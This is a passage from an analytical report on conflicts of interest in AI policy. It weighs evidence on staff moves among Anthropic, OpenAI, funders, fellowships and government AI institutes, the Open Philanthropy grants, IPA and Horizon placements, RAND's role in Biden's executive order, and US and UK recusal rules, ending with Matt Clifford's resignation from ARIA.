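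The 9.3% is also correct only if all 14 worked on AI in government, and the 20% only if all 14 now do policy work. If only seven did policy work, the former officials' share of the policy team would fall to 10%.

The tracker has no figures for other industries, so there is no basis for calling Anthropic's share high or low. Its hiring would be ordinary for a large company in a regulated industry if former officials of the last administration also filled a fifth of the policy jobs at drug companies and banks, but it would need explaining if they filled only a twentieth.

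### Engineers moving between companies

The most widely quoted figures on movement between the companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) also gave retention rates of 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that Anthropic's figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. It therefore excludes the much larger workforce the company has hired since.

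SignalFire compiles its reports from its own database of people's jobs. Its *State of Talent Report* (2026) says that the database covers more than 650 million people and that the firm uses it to help its portfolio companies hire. SignalFire left Meta's AI staff out of its figures on frontier companies because LinkedIn does not list them separately from the rest of Meta, so the firm's counts depend partly on LinkedIn's categories. As an investor in start-ups, SignalFire has some interest in showing that a start-up is winning. Outsiders also cannot inspect the database to reproduce the ratios, though neither fact makes the ratios wrong.

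The ratios also don't show how many people moved. Eight to one could mean 80 engineers moving one way and 10 the other, or 800 and 100. If SignalFire compared numbers of people and not rates, the size of the companies could explain much of the gap. Suppose DeepMind had 4,000 engineers and Anthropic 500 (both figures are invented), and 1% of each group moved to the other company in a year. Forty people would go to Anthropic and five to DeepMind, a ratio of eight to one, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to move. SignalFire cautioned that some imbalance was to be expected because DeepMind's team is larger and longer-serving, but still called the scale "striking".

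SignalFire's 2026 report has no new figures on moves between the companies, but Zeki Data, a British data company, produced some in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, and warned that this may miss some staff.

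Zeki also compared arrivals with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios reflect growth as much as loyalty. If two companies of equal size each lost ten engineers a year, and one hired 20 people while the other hired 200, their ratios would be 2 and 20. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, against 27% at DeepMind.

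Both firms' figures suggest that many technical staff are moving to Anthropic, so government testers recruited from its rivals probably have a growing number of former teammates there. But Zeki left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its data would miss a governance lead such as Jade Leung or an executive such as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Neither firm separated safety researchers from other engineers or counted moves to government institutes and nonprofits.

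### Where GovAI and MATS fellows go

Fellowships matter to the argument about a closed circle because many people enter the field through them. MATS, the largest of those with published figures, is a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it has trained 446 fellows in four years, under mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, GovAI, METR and RAND. A newcomer can therefore meet a future employer and learn which problems the employer considers important before applying for a first job.

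About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. An earlier recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND and METR. This total combines companies, a government institute, a think tank and nonprofits, so it doesn't show how many alumni went to each.

"Working in AI safety" is also a loose category. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, or making models more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge quantities of text. One of the two described the job as both alignment and pretraining, so someone sorting job titles could count it as either safety or capabilities work.

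A record 74 people took part in GovAI's three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which lists Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places alumni went that year. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* also lists the British, American and European governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, CSET, RAND and leading universities. These lists show that alumni have gone to AI companies, think tanks and governments, but they don't include how many went to each.

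The nearest thing to a breakdown comes from outside the two organisations. The forum post *Where do AI safety fellows go?* analysed 647 online profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. It found that about 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. That would put more than 40% of the whole group at nonprofits, and less than 40% in safety jobs at companies, governments and universities combined. The results rely on AI tools and quick personal judgements, and the post offers them only as a rough guide.

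Missing alumni add more uncertainty. The author estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, and 80% of those people work in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the missing half do. The true share is probably below 80%, because people who leave the field have less reason to advertise a safety fellowship. One commenter made this point about the many MATS alumni the search had missed, but added that some senior people may hide the fellowship to avoid unwanted messages.

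Only 12.4% of the fellows in the post's data had done another such fellowship beforehand, so the programmes seem to draw most of their recruits from outside, which counts somewhat against the picture of a closed circle. GovAI's strongest links were with three other AI governance programmes, ERA (13 people), IAPS (nine) and Talos (seven). GovAI and MATS are not among the ten most strongly linked pairs, the weakest of which had four people in common. Newcomers to policy and newcomers to technical research seem to enter by largely separate routes, though they may later work for the same employers. However, people often leave junior fellowships off their profiles, so the real overlap is probably larger.

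An unchecked, unsigned online analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS includes a table whose figures add up to 81% of 106 respondents at frontier AI companies and 95% at AI safety organisations. At least three-quarters of respondents would have to belong to both groups. Some could, since companies have safety teams, but the accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, starting at 50%, so a coding error seems likely. The table is not evidence that four in five alumni join frontier companies, though it is a good reason to ask MATS for the original answers.

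### What a complete count would need

Nobody has published a complete record, with a comparison group, of moves among Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, OpenAI, GovAI, RAND and the two government institutes. To build one, researchers would have to choose the organisations in advance and list everyone who had worked there above a certain level, including those who stayed and those who left the field. Old copies of staff pages would help, since current ones omit past roles. For each person, researchers would need to record start and end dates, the kind of work, any board or advisory seat and any shares. They would also need to record who paid the salary, to identify IPA assignments and fellowships such as Horizon's.

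The researchers would then need to estimate how much movement to expect in a small field. Suppose that 100 people leave these organisations in a year, and that the same organisations offer 40% of the jobs that suit them (both numbers are invented). About 40 people would move to another organisation in the group even if connections played no part in hiring. If 60 did, the researchers would need to investigate the extra 20, some of whom might still have been hired for rare skills.

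The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, offers a model for comparing the careers of fellows with those of similar people who did not receive a fellowship. It uses commercial data from professional profiles to follow applicants to four public-sector fellowships in the United States for up to 19 years, including those who did not become fellows.

Researchers could do a similar study with MATS applicants. MATS reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer 2026 round. In the track for experimental research, roughly the top 600 applicants by combined score went on to the final stage. Researchers could compare how many applicants just above and just below that cutoff later worked at frontier companies or government institutes. Most of those above the cutoff still received no offer, so the study would need several years of applicants to detect anything but a large effect.

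## Disclosures, released documents and press investigations: when money and staff move together

Counts of staff moves don't show who paid for them. Some of this information is public, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for some grants, journalists obtained personnel papers and a private email, and American nonprofits have to file accounts. These records are good evidence of who gave money to whom, but weaker evidence of what effect the money had.

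### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. In its published reasons, which OpenAI's staff reviewed beforehand, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would visit the office about once a week and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

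Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote on the same page that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable partners, largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers it had relied on, so readers cannot tell whether Amodei and Christiano helped to recommend their own employer.

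One purpose of the grant was to build closer ties. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would improve the career options of researchers interested in safety, and it offered to connect OpenAI with other groups concerned about AI risk, including another of its grantees. Open Philanthropy had announced these links itself, although reporters later described such links as a hidden network.

OpenAI could also have influenced Open Philanthropy. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if even that sum meant little to OpenAI, the company's gain was the public backing of a respected safety funder.

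Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the question proved hard to answer. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a single director's effect is difficult to establish. The commenter thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised outside money and created its for-profit arm sooner. Another participant replied that research is unpredictable, so extra money at an early stage might have mattered more than the commenter thought.

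### Karnofsky's moves to Carnegie and Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, where he is chief executive and she is president. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, her former employer, while he was a leader of the largest AI safety funder.

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, whose president was then Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Karnofsky said he no longer did much grantmaking but people might think he did, which was a particular problem because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to work with people outside his usual circle. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

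One reader objected that the conflict of interest was more alarming in someone trying to shape national policy, since few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky accepted that the conflict was significant and would not go away. His wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. But he pointed out that he had publicly favoured a pause, and he expected most of what he advocated to reduce the value of her shares, if it affected them at all.

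According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he wrote at Carnegie about the principles behind if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop if its model reaches a stated dangerous capability. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of such commitments. Anthropic did not announce the appointment, and Mathews and Goldman reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

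Readers of Karnofsky's Carnegie work could allow for his marriage only if they knew about it, and they could not learn of it from the think tank's name alone. He also argued that voluntary promises were insufficient and that governments would have to impose stricter rules, so his work was not simply a case for letting companies regulate themselves. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Trust a year after Karnofsky joined the company. They had worked together at Carnegie, but that does not prove that either helped the other get a post.

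### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 was a more straightforward conflict. In 2023 he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes reported that Tuna wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) says the vehicle's purpose is to reinvest the returns.

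After the transfer, the couple could no longer profit personally, but a rise in Anthropic's share price would still leave them with more money to donate. People who have promised to give away most of their fortune may care about that as much as about their own wealth.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, may soon have a larger interest in Anthropic. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that it was expected to be one of two main channels for new giving after Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Many Anthropic employees plan to donate, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving as the largest organisation that could receive significant funds. These donations would reverse the direction of 2017, when the funder gave money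 to a company. A think tank that takes the funder's grants could soon depend partly on the value of Anthropic's shares while advising governments on how to regulate Anthropic.

### How an IPA assignment works

An IPA assignment begins with a written agreement between a federal agency and a university, nonprofit or other eligible employer. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, sets out the rules in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The person must have worked for the outside employer for at least 90 days. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

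The two organisations negotiate who pays, and OPM advises that whichever benefits more should pay more. Some people receive a temporary federal appointment. Others go "on detail", working for the agency while remaining employees of the outside organisation for most purposes. They can lead projects and assign tasks, but they cannot rate or discipline federal staff.

Either the outside employer or the agency can end the assignment at any time, and it ends immediately if the person loses the outside job. The employer therefore has some power over the person even if it has no say in the daily work. Conflict-of-interest law bars people on assignment from matters in which they, their close family or their outside employer have a financial interest. OPM's summary of that law does not mention the employer's donors.

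Nobody knows how many people hold such posts. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) recommended that OPM collect complete data, but OPM disagreed. The four agencies it examined used the programme to bring in leading scientists, but participants made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. Those agencies did not include the White House or the Commerce Department, so the figure is a poor guide to how common such assignments are in AI policy.

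### Buchanan and the limits on chip exports

Ben Buchanan's case is unusual because documents show who paid him. He was running a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET when Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired him for the Biden White House on an IPA assignment. Georgetown University, which houses CSET, kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

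Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's government work. His link to Open Philanthropy came through CSET, which received $97 million from the funder between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its income. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. The article presents this as a case of people with ties to a technology investor pursuing policies that the investor's company wanted, though it acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

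Buchanan told the newspaper that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

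His earlier work supports part of that reply. He gave evidence to the Senate on export controls in July 2019 (Buchanan, 2019), and in the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Anthropic did not yet exist, so loyalty to the company cannot explain the origin of his views. However, Open Philanthropy was already CSET's main funder and could have influenced them.

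In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traces his conviction to research from 2018 to 2020 on how AI improves with more computing power. He thinks the strongest evidence was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic. Anthropic's future founders therefore influenced him, but through published research that anyone could check. Both critics and defenders of the network could cite this.

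Buchanan also says that no single adviser could control the decision. A small group in the White House argued for the limits, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, supported them, but other agencies had to agree. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the first limits appeared. The first limits were weaker than Buchanan wanted, especially on the equipment used to make chips. This is his own account, and he has reason to present the process as careful. He has since become a professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. That makes it less likely that he was working towards a company job.

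Many other people supported tighter limits. In September 2025, Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would make chip makers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was urging senators to remove the provision. But this support came three years after the first limits, when AI was far more prominent, so it does not prove that another group of officials would have acted in 2022. Buchanan is proud that his group moved before the rest of the world noticed. It is therefore more plausible that the group influenced when the United States adopted such limits than that the country would never have adopted them otherwise.

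### Horizon's fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays its fellows itself, so a donor's money can support someone working in a senator's office. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) brought the programme to wide attention. By then, fellows worked for the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI, while Blumenthal was proposing to license companies working on advanced AI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, on congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

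Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying the fellows through Horizon hid the connection to Open Philanthropy, and called for full disclosure.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, does not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He added that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophic risks, and denied that money motivated it or its grantees.

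An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates these replies. In it, the funder invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The invitation could attract like-minded applicants even if nobody later screened them for their beliefs.

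The senators' offices described their fellows' roles as limited. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's said its fellow was a biosecurity specialist with little part in AI policy. Offices have a reason to play down an outsider's influence, and Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' likely tasks.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the person | Who directs the work |
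|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal job | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| IPA assignment like Buchanan's | Agency, through the outside employer | Agency, with the employer's agreement | Agency |
| IPA assignment without reimbursement | Outside employer | Agency, with the employer's agreement | Agency |
| Horizon fellow in Congress | Horizon, with donors' money | Horizon selects the fellow; an office agrees to take them | Congressional office |

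Horizon has since found other donors. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The couple's real share could be higher because they also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at other charities, and filings can list those gifts under the charity's name.

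In its review of 2025, Horizon counted more than 150 people whom its programmes had helped move into technology policy in three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The 2025 fellowship had 27 members, its largest group until then. In 2026 Horizon was recruiting fellows to start in 2027 in posts of up to two years in agencies, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

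Congress still has few AI specialists of its own. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, October 2026) found that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though one Republican, Nathaniel Moran, was about to hire a fellow to do so. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary once government had enough permanent experts.

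### RAND, licensing and the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in April 2023, $10 million for biosecurity in May and another $10.5 million in October. Matheny, by then RAND's president, could decide how to spend all of it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists some of the uses of the October gift, including a training programme in technology policy and a centre for research on China.

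Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy recommended that gift while he was a director of Anthropic and Matheny was one of its trustees. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Trust for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake. The gift was for RAND's work, not for Matheny personally. But a review limited to financial interests would have missed that an Anthropic director had recommended a large gift for an Anthropic trustee to allocate.

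In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, privately emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email, said the plan was unfinished, and denied that Open Philanthropy's money had affected its recommendations.

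Critics argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on those companies and spare small ones. Both effects are possible, since a rule that applies only above a certain size is expensive for today's leaders but may also deter a start-up about to reach that size. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Alstott's plan therefore cannot have simply repeated what Anthropic wanted, even though Matheny had a seat on Anthropic's Trust.

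RAND's role in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is better evidence of influence, because RAND staff supplied text. The order's requirements for developers of powerful models to report to the government were mainly in section 4. That December, Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in that section. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting before Biden signed the order, though a spokesperson later described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Politico that its role was to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role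 in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

In his letter, Cruz also compares the order with Alstott's testimony to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023, and finds all six of Alstott's recommendations in the order. That is more informative than a list of shared employers. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND may already have known what the White House was planning. Officials may have adopted his ideas, or he may have recommended things they had already decided to do. Comparing RAND's dated drafts with the White House's earlier versions could show which happened.

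### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz had begun his inquiry in July 2024 with letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He asked for the names and duties of people on IPA assignments and copies of their agreements. In his letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had reported finishing all the actions due within 180 days under Biden's order but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that outsiders paid by other organizations had done much of the work, though he acknowledged that agencies might also have reassigned existing staff.

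Cruz had good reason to request the agreements, since the government had no complete central record and the terms of payment matter. Buchanan's papers later showed that an IPA assignment need not involve a donor's money. But Cruz's conclusions went much further than his evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* describes "Big Tech companies" as paying the salaries, yet its main examples are the private giving of Moskovitz and of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and neither shows that a company paid anyone.

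The letters also contain factual errors. The July letter called Paul Christiano the head of the US AI Safety Institute, but Elizabeth Kelly was running it. The September letter to Matheny described him as a current member of Anthropic's Trust, nine months after he had left, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies that did not own it. The letter correctly said that Open Philanthropy had funded RAND and Horizon, and added that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Horizon also placed fellows at RAND, so Matheny had a role at both the organization placing the fellows and the one hosting them.

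In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* notes that GovAI had lobbied American policymakers, collaborated with UK AISI on research and co-hosted a conference with it in San Francisco. It adds that draft NIST guidance on the misuse of AI cited GovAI several times. These facts are evidence that GovAI sought influence and had some. But the law Cruz cited concerns people who act for a foreign principal, and his announcement does not identify a government directing GovAI's work.

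### Whether the money changed policy

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its AI grantees fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. A funder has reason to emphasise its influence when explaining its grants and to play it down when answering a critical reporter. But Berger's claim and Levine's replies are compatible, because a funder can use a grant to put someone in a useful post without telling them what to think.

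Funders tend to choose people who already agree with them, so agreement between a donor and a grantee is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. The money can still change the advice that politicians receive. In a hypothetical case, 20 congressional offices each take a technology fellow. Ordinary recruitment would place someone mainly concerned about catastrophic risks in four of those offices, while a fellowship that attracts such people would do so in 12. Eight more offices would then hear that concern from their own staff, even though no fellow had changed their views.

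But if most of those offices would otherwise have had no specialist, and might have relied on company lobbyists, the fellowship would have added 12 advisers worried about catastrophes and eight with other priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon he feared that Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before its attention moved on. If he was right, even a well-informed adviser on future dangers could displace work on bias or privacy.

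Researchers could use Horizon's matching process to investigate this, since some offices that want a fellow presumably fail to get one. They could compare the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions of those offices with those of similar offices that received a fellow, before and after the placement. They would also need to record what each fellow believed on arrival, because an office may have asked for someone who shared the senator's existing views.

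## Official decisions on conflicts of interest: recusal, resignation and removal

When someone at a public body takes a post with an AI company, or arrives from one, the government soon has to decide what that person may work on, even though research has not settled whether money and staff moves change policy. Three such cases arose in 2026. Matt Clifford resigned as chair of a British research agency after joining Anthropic. Paul Christiano stayed at CAISI after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, but gave up all model testing. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

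### American rules on shares, second posts and later jobs

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) makes it a crime, punishable by prison, for American officials to take part "personally and substantially" in matters in which they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers the financial interests of an official's spouse and children under 18, any organisation the official serves as a director, trustee or employee, and any employer with whom the official is negotiating about a job.

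The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires officials to recuse themselves from a "particular matter" only if it would have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests. A CAISI tester who owned Anthropic shares could not evaluate a Claude model, because a bad result might lower the share price. The same tester could probably still study how to write better chemistry test questions in general.

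An agency can waive the bar if the official discloses the interest beforehand and the person responsible for the appointment finds, in writing, that the interest is too small to affect the work. The public can ask to see the waiver. Regulations also exempt small holdings, but only in publicly traded companies.

Under a separate federal regulation on impartiality, people who arrive from industry should normally stay out of any contract, agreement or similar matter involving an employer they left within the past year, if a reasonable person would question their fairness. Their agency can still let them take part if its need for them outweighs that concern.

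Officials may join a company they have dealt with, but the law limits what they can do for it afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* permanently bars people who worked personally on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, from lobbying the government about it for someone else. The bar lasts two years if the matter was only under their general responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department about anything for one year after leaving.

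If a director of CAISI negotiates a testing agreement with a company and then goes to work there, the director may never ask the government to change that agreement on the company's behalf. The director may still explain to new colleagues how CAISI negotiates, provided that someone else contacts the government and the director reveals no confidential information. The lifetime bar also would not cover general testing guidance for all developers, because such guidance does not involve specific parties. Elizabeth Kelly was therefore free to join Anthropic after running the institute.

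The rules are looser for special government employees, the legal term for part-time and temporary advisers who may serve up to 130 days a year. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spread out his days and reached that limit in March 2026, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He then became co-chair of a presidential council on science and technology whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

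The criminal ban on financial conflicts of interest also applies to special government employees, but those on advisory committees can get a waiver if the official who appoints them certifies that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Advisers who served fewer than 60 days in their last year are also exempt from the one-year ban on lobbying their old department. A government that wants advice from people with careers elsewhere has to accept some outside interests, but an adviser who serves for less than 60 days can still have as much influence as a full-time official has in a year.

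### British rules after ACOBA

In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules apply to ministers, civil servants and special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers. For two years after leaving office, former ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before taking any outside job, and they usually may not lobby the government. Departments decide most other cases, so most people who leave UK AISI for a company need, at most, their department's approval.

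Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled the most senior cases. It could publish its advice but could not punish anyone who ignored it. One of its last cases concerned Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister and then became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA did not oppose either job, but advised him not to lobby the government for the companies.

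The government then closed ACOBA and divided its work. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, deals with senior officials and special advisers. The government can also ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay. This gives the rules some force for ministers, though a few months' severance is small compared with what an AI company can offer.

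The Business Appointment Rules cover people who have left their posts, while the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies covers those still in post. Board members must declare their interests and avoid any conflict that others could reasonably perceive, even if it never affects a decision. The Code is stricter than the American criminal law, which requires an actual financial interest, but the appointing department decides how to apply it.

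### Friendships, beliefs and jobs nobody has offered

Both countries' rules work best on interests that officials can list on a form. The American criminal law covers shares held by an official's spouse but not by a former housemate, as Dario Amodei was to Christiano. The impartiality regulation covers little beyond relatives, members of the same household and recent business ties. The field is so small that a rule against testing friends' work would leave hardly anyone qualified to test some models.

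Shared beliefs are even harder to regulate. A tester convinced that biological weapons are the greatest danger will spend more time on them, whether that conviction came from a funder, a fellowship or the evidence. A government that disqualified people for such views would lose most experts on the subject, and could treat any inconvenient opinion as a conflict of interest.

Recusal rules only partly cover the hope of a future job. American officials must recuse themselves once they start negotiating with a company for a job, but not while they are only hoping for an offer. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a teaching text on government ethics, describes federal ethics law as an attempt "to regulate what it cannot prohibit", the attraction of private employment. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's study, patent examiners were more generous even to firms located near those that later hired them. Few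 of these examiners could have been negotiating with all the nearby firms, so a rule triggered by negotiation would have missed much of the favouritism.

If the recusal rule applied earlier, to any company an official might one day want to work for, UK AISI's engineers would have to declare an interest in nearly every company they test. The institutes can reduce the risk more easily by having two people sign each report, because leaving out a fault would then require the agreement of a colleague with different ambitions.

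### Matt Clifford's two posts

Clifford, a venture capitalist, wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, helped to build the taskforce that became UK AISI, and advised the prime minister until 2025. From 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In 2026 he accepted a job as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair.

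The science minister later gave Parliament the dates (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July. They used the code for board members to assess whether they could manage the actual and perceived conflicts well enough for him to stay. In August they agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other measures would keep the company from gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

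His appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds concerns AI or relies on it. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident, and whether any conflict would be too great to manage by recusal.

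ARIA also has a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the news site Sifted. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had no part in those dealings and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

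Matt Clifford decided on 6 September to step down as Aria chair and announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as not wanting his new job at Anthropic to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

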